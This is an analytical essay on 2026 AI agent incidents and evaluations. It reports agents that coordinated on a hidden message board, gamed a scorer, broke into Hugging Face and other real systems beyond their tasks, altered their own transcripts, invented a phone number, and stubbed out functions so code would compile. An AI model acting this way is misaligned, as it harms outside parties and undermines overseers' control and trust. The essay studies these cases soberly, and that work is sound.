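The agents' goal rested on a mistaken assumption about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a shortcut to the correct answers. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and assumed from it that the scorer would check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI's version did not. According to OpenAI, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had an answer that would have passed, though the extra work did not improve their scores.

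A team of people who spent three days like this would have shown stamina and organisation, but not good judgement about which problem to solve. In fairness, the paper did describe such a check, and an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so none could submit, look at the score and adjust. Some tried to send information about the scoring back to the others after they had finished. They had seen that the question mattered, but they never found out that they had been wrong.

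The failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it may seem. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI classifier had identified as the main coordinators of the intrusion. In One Useful Thing, Mollick suggests that many agents may have run out of tokens. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped at once and none had mentioned a shared deadline. They don't know whether the agents would have succeeded with more time. OpenAI reports that other agents later gained full control of one of its internal research clusters by 19 July, but the outside investigation did not cover those days.

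The quality of the coordination varied widely. One team had agreed that only one agent would update a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner stopped replying, another agent looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was blocking a shared queue with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause.

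### Impossible tasks and the agents that met them

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI reports that before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The two figures may differ because an agent can sometimes get the right answer without using the specified flaw. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

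Most of the agents on the board had been given impossible tasks, and failing those tasks showed nothing about their ability. They also tended to have large budgets, so they could keep going long after they had run out of sensible options. This made them a very unusual sample of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. An agent with a solvable task could finish it and stop, so it would be much less likely to join a three-day project to mislead the scorer.

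We can't calculate exactly how unusual these agents were, because OpenAI removed the precise number of agents from the published report. If it launched 20,000, about 6% used the board, and if it launched 80,000, 1.5% did. A company couldn't use either percentage to estimate how often its own agents would behave this way on ordinary work, where fewer tasks are impossible and budgets are usually smaller.

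The impossible tasks also affect what kind of evidence the incident provides. Much of what surprised people was the agents' propensity to keep going, help each other and ignore limits that many of them had recognised. The evidence for capability is what they managed to do once they began behaving this way.

### Whether it would happen again

OpenAI accidentally repeated part of the incident. Agents had used an earlier message board during training in May and June, but OpenAI erased their messages in early July when it rebuilt the service that held the board. The evaluation restarted on 7 July. By the next afternoon, new agents were communicating, and that night another agent, unaware of their channel, set up the main board. Agents therefore found ways to communicate more than once.

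This repetition is weaker evidence than it sounds, because tens of thousands of agents had the opportunity and only one or two had to take it. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to that model, so the model may simply have learned the habit. The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one experimental model. But setting up a message board is only the first stage, and the intrusion into Hugging Face happened once.

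An obvious next step would be to rerun the research model with one condition changed, such as a smaller budget or no impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not do this. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI has published one follow-up test, which measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the scaffold and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about how often the model would try under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the model would be any less able to break in when it did try, or whether it could sustain a long project that somebody had asked for.

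### The investigation as an instrument

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from one investigation, so its strengths and weaknesses affect every conclusion above. Wijk and colleagues planned a single two-day visit but returned twice over the following weeks. They started with about 80 transcripts, soon had about 285, and had about 1,300 by the last visit.

The extra data considerably changed the investigators' understanding. The set of 285 contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and after studying it they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. They had also thought that a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in a large collective project, but the fuller set showed that it was the name of an agent. If the investigation had ended in early August, it could have described a plan with phases instead of one busy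 coordinator.

The investigators tested the completeness of the final set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Few incident reports include a check like this. Agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so the transcripts were not entirely reliable. The investigators found only alterations that were small and obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

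OpenAI set the dates of the investigation and agreed its seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures, including the sizes of the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. But those conclusions are mainly about what the agents did and why, and the budget is one of the conditions that readers most need to know to assess a claim about capability.

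The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to make this much public, but CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* quotes Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that the company "redacted many important details".

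The most serious limitation for judging capability is that AI agents did most of the reading. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spot-checked the analysis but often had to trust it. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident.

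Wijk and colleagues warn that these analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and may have made the activity look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The agents on the board wrote constantly about owners, deadlines and vetoes, and a summary that repeats those words will make them sound well organised. The total number of messages is more trustworthy than the account of which projects they served, because the total came from relatively simple text searches and the account depended on a model's judgement. Results that someone can confirm without the transcripts, such as agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers, are safer still.

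More facts about the incident may still come out. A Reuters report from September, published by CNA, says that OpenAI's agents also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. If any of this communication took place during this evaluation, more of the runs may have influenced each other than the investigators could see.

### What people have concluded from it

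Mollick concludes that agents can plan, adjust their plans and coordinate over time. This fits the record well if it is about the agents as a group, since they passed notes, divided the work and made a chain of advances into Hugging Face. He goes further when he says that AIs can organise themselves over long periods and asks what role people will then have in organisations. A company's work usually requires agreement about what to do and a product of good enough quality. The incident provides little evidence about whether agents can manage either, because these agents shared one narrow aim and did not have to produce anything that a customer or colleague would accept.

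Many security specialists see the incident as a failure of basic precautions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that practitioners do not think AI reached a new milestone in cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the incident, but they argue that controlling agents remains an unsolved problem because the methods will have to improve as agents do.

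This is a more limited conclusion than Mollick's, and it mostly addresses a different question. Better precautions could have stopped the agents, but that doesn't show how much ability the agents needed without those precautions. An incident can also be evidence of long-horizon capability without being a milestone in cybersecurity. Skilled people have broken into companies for decades, and an agent that did the same over several days would have completed a long task even if it used no new techniques.

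Others put even more weight on human failures. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents and that commentators too readily accepted the industry's story about how powerful they were. His suspicion is reasonable, since an AI company may benefit from its models seeming powerful even when it is apologising for them. But he rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking", which is hard to reconcile with transcripts in which agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on.

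Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises a popular retelling by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of agent "civilizations" and compared one coordinator to Alexander the Great. She argues that this language distracts from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had seen months earlier. She is right that agents can divide up work without feeling loyalty to each other. The evidence of capability therefore doesn't depend on the emotional language, because it rests on whether the agents completed a chain of dependent steps.

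METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) stresses that policymakers need factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter told the senators that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. That claim doesn't depend on what happened at Hugging Face, because METR has its own measurements of long tasks, though they are imprecise. In Krishnan's account, Painter instead used the incident to argue that companies should disclose more so that others can learn from such events.

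Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, drew a bolder lesson at the same hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he describes a group of about a thousand agents and predicts that companies which automate AI research will have groups hundreds of times larger. He may be right about their size, but the incident can't show how ability grows with group size, because it involved only one group. That group's size was already causing problems. Its busiest coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and agents with different projects got in each other's way. A much larger group might overcome this if people designed good coordination tools, or it might waste even more of its work.

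## From counts of incidents to rates

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published incidents besides the one at Hugging Face, and dozens of cases were available. A count of these cases can't by itself show how often agents misbehave or how capable they are, because it also depends on which incidents people find and publish.

### How a worse record can look better

Suppose a company makes N runs and a share p of them contain an unwanted event. The company notices a share d of those events, considers a share s of the ones it notices to be notable, and discloses a share q of the notable ones. The public can then expect to hear about

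published incidents = N · p · d · s · q.

Only p describes how often the agents misbehave. The table follows two invented companies through each stage.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Runs with an unwanted event | 100 | 500 |
| Events the company notices | 50 | 50 |
| Events it considers notable | 20 | 10 |
| Events it discloses | 18 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each run their agents a million times. Company B's agents misbehave five times as often as Company A's, but Company A publishes 18 incidents and Company B publishes 2. Dividing these counts by the number of runs still makes Company A look worse. Readers also need to know how thoroughly each company looked for incidents and how it chose which ones to publish.

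These quantities can change from month to month within one company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), until June 2026 agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human workday. Even if the agents misbehaved no more often per hour, that growth would have more than tripled the number of events per human workday.

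Companies also change how they monitor agents and what they disclose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. A company that installs one may record more attempts and fewer completed incidents, even if its agents try just as often. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet citing Bloomberg, reports that in October the US administration told AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. If companies publish more incidents after that, the instruction may be the reason.

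### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

The selection is easiest to see in METR's catalogue, because METR explains where each group of cases came from. The 18 cases from its own evaluations were the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions, so they are likely to be more striking than a typical case. METR adds that there were probably also attempts to cheat that didn't succeed. To estimate how often agents cheated in these evaluations, we would divide the number of all cheating runs, not just these 18, by the total number of runs.

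For the public cases, METR had a language model search published documents and kept every individual incident described in enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, a developer's published reports on a model's abilities and behaviour, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by these counts would partly measure how open they are. Anthropic would look seven times as bad as OpenAI, and a company that published nothing would have a count of zero.

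Comparing incident counts between Anthropic's own models is not much more reliable. The catalogue has 13 public incidents involving Claude Mythos Preview, 7 involving Opus 4.7 and 1 involving Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more than the others, but Anthropic may also have tested it more heavily, monitored it more closely or written more about it.

METR reports that no agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

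### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total number of test runs as well as the number that went wrong, so readers can calculate a rate. It covers the test mentioned earlier, in which an agent invented people to argue for its code. AISI ran this cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

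AISI's security staff first noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AISI then stopped the evaluation and reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. Because the review also covered the uneventful runs, we can calculate a rate of 10/122, or 8.2%.

If the runs were independent and all had the same underlying rate, we could also say how far luck might have affected this figure. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small counts, gives a 95% interval of

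(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With p̂ = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval runs from 4.5% to 14.4%.

AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's, so we can work out a rate for each model.

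| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave Mythos 5. If AISI had given every model the same number of runs and each model had kept its own rate, the combined rate would have been about 3.4%. Neither figure describes any particular model, and the interval of 4.5% to 14.4% doesn't contain the rate observed for Mythos 5.

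The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material it had left behind. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If the dependence between runs made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. This wider interval still assumes we know how strong the dependence was, and finding that out would take a close study of which agents found what.

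The conditions varied too. AISI compared two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. That may have encouraged it to look elsewhere, as impossible tasks seem to have done in the Hugging Face incident. But some agents also looked elsewhere when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case.

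All the runs also had open internet access and reduced safeguards. Anthropic responded that the prompts set no specific limits on how agents could use the internet, Business Standard reports. The rate of one run in twelve is not a good estimate for a company whose agents have clear limits and the usual safeguards. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

The selection of these 122 runs is also biased, because AISI examined this evaluation closely after something in it set off an alarm. If AISI had run ten evaluations of the same size and the other nine contained nothing similar, the rate across all ten would be 10 in 1,220, or 0.8%. AISI has begun auditing its past evaluations for comparable behaviour, and the results could move the overall estimate in either direction.

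Even a perfect estimate would measure propensity rather than capability, because AISI counted how often agents did something nobody had asked them to do. The five models with no such runs may have been just as able to do it. A run also counted towards the ten however badly the agent carried out its plan, and the most serious attempts failed. An agent that was better at the challenge might have had a lower rate, since it could have solved the challenge as intended and stopped. To measure capability, AISI would have had to give agents a defined task and count how many succeeded.

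### What the companies found when they searched

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face incident. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic dates the earliest incident to April, so it may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

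SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first search missed a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. A chart of these incidents by publication date would wrongly suggest that they began in the summer, because that is when people started looking for them.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, compared with AISI's one in twelve, but the two rates measure different things. AISI counted runs, whereas one of Anthropic's incidents covered several. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. The first three incidents therefore involved at least six runs, which raises the rate to at least one in 23,500. Another difference is that Anthropic counted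 access to real systems, while AISI included failed attempts.

The denominator can change the result far more. The Next Web reports that Anthropic eventually scanned 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July, and lists four models that had reached the open internet. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but a useful denominator includes only runs in which the event could have happened. If most of those runs had no way to reach an outside system, including them makes the agents look safer without providing evidence about what they would do with access.

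The four incidents may also have shared a cause. All occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that attacks a real website because it believes the site is part of an exercise shows a different propensity from one that knows the site is off limits. The website's owner can reasonably count both as "unauthorised access", since the intrusion is the same, but that count is a poor estimate of how often agents knowingly ignore limits.

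Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own isolation software to reach outside resources. How reassuring this is depends on the number of runs and on how many escapes the monitors would miss. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 runs and one in a million for 3 million. If the monitors catch only half of all escapes, these limits double.

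In October Anthropic widened the review to behaviour it considers less serious than the earlier cases. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) explains that the company started with cybersecurity evaluations and later added web-search tests, its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. In one published case, an agent submitted a real form when it was supposed to stop before the last step. The number of published incidents rose partly because Anthropic was searching more places for more kinds of behaviour.

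ITmedia also notes that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which reveals rare behaviour. A company that tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to have an incident to report.

A count also depends on what we treat as one incident. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. We could count these as 20 incidents, one repeated mistake or one faulty test, and each choice would be defensible if we applied it consistently.

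OpenAI's disclosures raise the same difficulty. By mid-October, according to Fortune, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. AISI also counted 19, but those were actions within ten runs of one evaluation. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped testing environments, according to a headline alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The difference between 19 and 80 might mean that OpenAI had published only some of its cases, or that the state drew the boundaries between incidents differently. To turn either number into a rate, we would need to know how many runs someone searched, what they searched for and how many of those runs gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave.

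Older safety reporting systems have the same limitation. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that reports in its adverse-event database can't show how often a drug causes a side effect, because many cases go unreported and a report doesn't prove that the drug was responsible. NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation, cautions that the number of voluntary reports doesn't show how common a problem is. Both systems are still valuable because a few detailed reports can reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to measure. AISI's incident has already revealed such a hazard. AISI had not previously seen an agent target real people in this way, and it now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to justify internet access case by case.

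### A record of ordinary work

A record of work that people actually wanted done, including the failures, would be useful evidence about capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports figures of this kind for tasks that researchers gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without any human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

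These figures are closer to what an employer wants to know than a count of incidents is. Researchers chose the tasks because they needed the results, and the figures include failures whether or not they were newsworthy. But the figures still depend on how OpenAI judged success and which tasks its researchers chose to hand over.

In its September report, OpenAI said it had used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and had left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for November, but the earlier version shows how much excluding uncertain tasks can affect a success rate. Suppose the classifier finds 46 successes and 54 failures, and can't decide on another 50 tasks. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 150 tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

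The classifier can make mistakes too. If it recognised every success but also accepted one failure in ten, it would report a success rate of 46% when the true rate was 40%. This may matter less for the comparison between March and October if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. They might not have, because a more capable agent may be better at making unfinished work look finished.

"Without intervention" is a strict condition. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes more than doubles the success rate on those tasks. The unaided rate is the right measure for someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight, but it understates what a researcher can get done by checking in occasionally, especially since a ten-second correction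 and an hour of repairs both count as interventions.

March and October are hard to compare mainly because people choose which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may come from a change in the tasks researchers hand over. In an invented example, agents succeed at 75% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months. In March, researchers hand over 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, and the agents complete 15 + 8 = 23. By October, researchers have learned what agents are good at, and they hand over 55 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. The agents now complete about 46 of the 100 tasks, although they haven't improved.

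The doubling could also understate how much the agents improved. According to the September report, researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on, and the tasks within each time band may have become harder too. Other evidence, including METR's and AISI's tests, suggests that agents improved a good deal between March and October. It would therefore be surprising if the whole increase came from better delegation, though we can't tell from this record how much of it did.

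OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March. If rerunning them is impractical, it could estimate a success rate p for each kind of task k and weight it by that kind's share w of the March tasks:

adjusted October rate = Σ w(k, March) · p(k, October).

In the invented example, the adjusted rate is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%, the same as before, which correctly shows no improvement. The method works only if the categories are narrow enough. If researchers started choosing the easier tasks within each category, the adjustment would not correct for this.

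OpenAI's breakdown shows that success rates vary widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated an unaided success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. For a team that wants help with serving code, the 25% figure is more relevant than any overall average.

We also can't compare the 46% directly with a benchmark time horizon. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and that Google's manage about 9 minutes. He puts estimates based on METR's benchmark at 33 and 41 times those lengths. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code well, that could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues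 in its own code, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer several hours.

Other companies' figures may use a different denominator. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights tasks by the time they would take people. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on only the tasks that people delegated. If a company's staff gave agents only a few easy jobs, the agents could succeed at 90% of them while leading only 2% of the company's work.

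## Case studies and open-world evaluations

A success rate such as OpenAI's 46% doesn't show what happened in any one task. To learn how an agent gets through a long project, where it gets stuck and who gets it moving again, researchers have to follow a single project closely, as they do in an open-world evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues recognise one by asking five questions:

1. Does it take place among live users, services or platforms, rather than in a closed test environment?
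2. Would the task take a person days or weeks, with many interdependent steps?
3. Are there few enough tasks for researchers to inspect each one closely?
4. May people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test?
5. Do researchers judge the result mainly by analysing the agent's logs, rather than by one score across many runs?

No single criterion determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. In February 2025 Anthropic livestreamed its model Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. The game is a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the experiment because it was a single long task that people judged by watching what the agent did. The agent spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game, while most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. The classification of a task can also depend on how it is graded. OpenAI designed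 its GDPval test for expert human graders, but people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model, which is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

A planned study differs from an incident mainly in the order of events. The researchers choose the task, set the conditions, arrange the recording and define success before they know the outcome. In the Replit case, people picked out the deletion as the event of interest only after it happened. The researchers in a planned study also know how many attempts they made.

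### An app in Apple's App Store

Kapoor and colleagues run their evaluations under the name CRUX, and the first was the App Store test mentioned earlier. They wanted to know whether an agent could handle the bureaucratic side of releasing software, so the app itself could be simple. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's compliance forms and respond to any objections from Apple's reviewers. The main test of success was whether the app appeared in the store. The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable interventions from those that reflected the agent's limitations.

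The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can browse the web and run for days. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, which took the team about eight hours and $50 to set up. The team then did two dry runs, which stopped before submitting anything to Apple, and fixed several faults these exposed. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. An agent that knows it is being tested might hide a bad propensity, but publishing an app would still show that it has the ability to do so.

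In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Nearly all of the cost came from checking for the decision, partly because the researchers had the scaffold wake the agent every 5 minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through the wait, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

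People intervened five times. Only the intervention over the misplaced credentials was avoidable. The other four had little to do with the agent's ability. One was needed because OpenClaw crashed, and three involved steps reserved for a person, such as approving a two-factor login or the public release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

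The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, a problem nobody would have found from the result alone. The researchers suspect that their warning about avoidable requests encouraged this. Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors, so its approval is weak evidence of the quality of the work.

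The 45 minutes of building and submitting were about 0.3% of the ten days, so the run is weak evidence that an agent can sustain ten days of connected work. It provides some evidence about whether an agent can keep track of its situation over that period, and the one avoidable failure was a failure to do so. The task could easily have been longer in METR's sense. If Apple's reviewers had rejected the app, the agent would have had to work out what they wanted, change the app and try again. They raised no substantive objections, so we don't know how the agent would have handled a rejection.

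### Six days on a research question

Princeton University describes a plan to run new CRUX experiments every one to two months. One of them, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents enough work to fill the time they were allowed. The researchers gave each agent the central question of an AI paper that was not yet public, then asked authors from each paper to grade the result. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Both agents were Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model use, access to graphics processors, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

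The graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent diagnosed and fixed the fault. People intervened only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer prose. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

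The research itself was poor. The agent with the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such method could work. One grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

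A weak scaffold could have caused some of this, so the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the study, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

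The CRUX agents kept up technically connected work for days but didn't revise the project as a whole when the evidence called for it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed a similar weakness when they spent three days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. But the CRUX evidence comes from five runs, including two pilots, on two questions. The graders were coauthors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. Both models now have stronger successors, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026.

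The extra day also shows how the conditions of a planned study can change. The researchers granted it after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviews rated below the standard. The extra time gave the agents a better chance, which makes the negative result more convincing. If an agent had succeeded only after the extension, the study would not have shown that it could do the task in five days.

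### Three large pieces of software

Software engineers have tried much larger projects. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. A compiler translates code people write into instructions a machine can run. Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent.

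| | C compiler | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing but a specification and tests | 535,496 lines of Zig | An existing product |
| Result | 100,000 lines of Rust | Over a million added lines, mostly Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
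| People | One researcher, who designed the tests and scaffold | One engineer, who monitored the agents on most days | One engineer, backed by a team |

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini explains that he put most of his effort into tests and feedback that would let the agents guide themselves. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged its changes and started again with a fresh memory. The finished compiler passed about 99% of most test suites and could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It also had serious gaps. On one family of processors, it relied on GCC, a long-established compiler, for a step needed to start Linux. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with every optimisation turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

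Opinions of the compiler's quality varied widely. Kapoor and colleagues cite a bug report titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the first program that most beginners write. Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, examined the code in a review published by Modular and called it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed. These views are compatible, since agents built a working compiler in two weeks but few programmers would want to switch to it from the one they already use.

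By METR's criterion, much of this project was a collection of short tasks. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel and leaving a random selection of files to the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in those files, so each agent could work on different bugs. This turned one long task back into many shorter ones, although some faults still appeared only when two particular files were combined.

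The project to rewrite Bun in Rust began with a working program and a very thorough test suite. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the tests, which make more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, tried the method on three files and then applied it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. Two reviewing agents examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

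Sumner had to correct the process several times. Two minutes after the main translation began, agents were disrupting each other's work with version-control commands, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, when asked to make the code compile, agents did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

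Sumner merged the Rust version only after every test had passed on all platforms, and he checked by hand that none was being skipped. Users and developers still found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old Zig version but no longer did. In one case, a line of code that looked the same in both languages ran in every Zig build but disappeared from the Rust build that users received. Sumner says his team has fixed all 19 regressions and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has used the new version in its own coding product since June.

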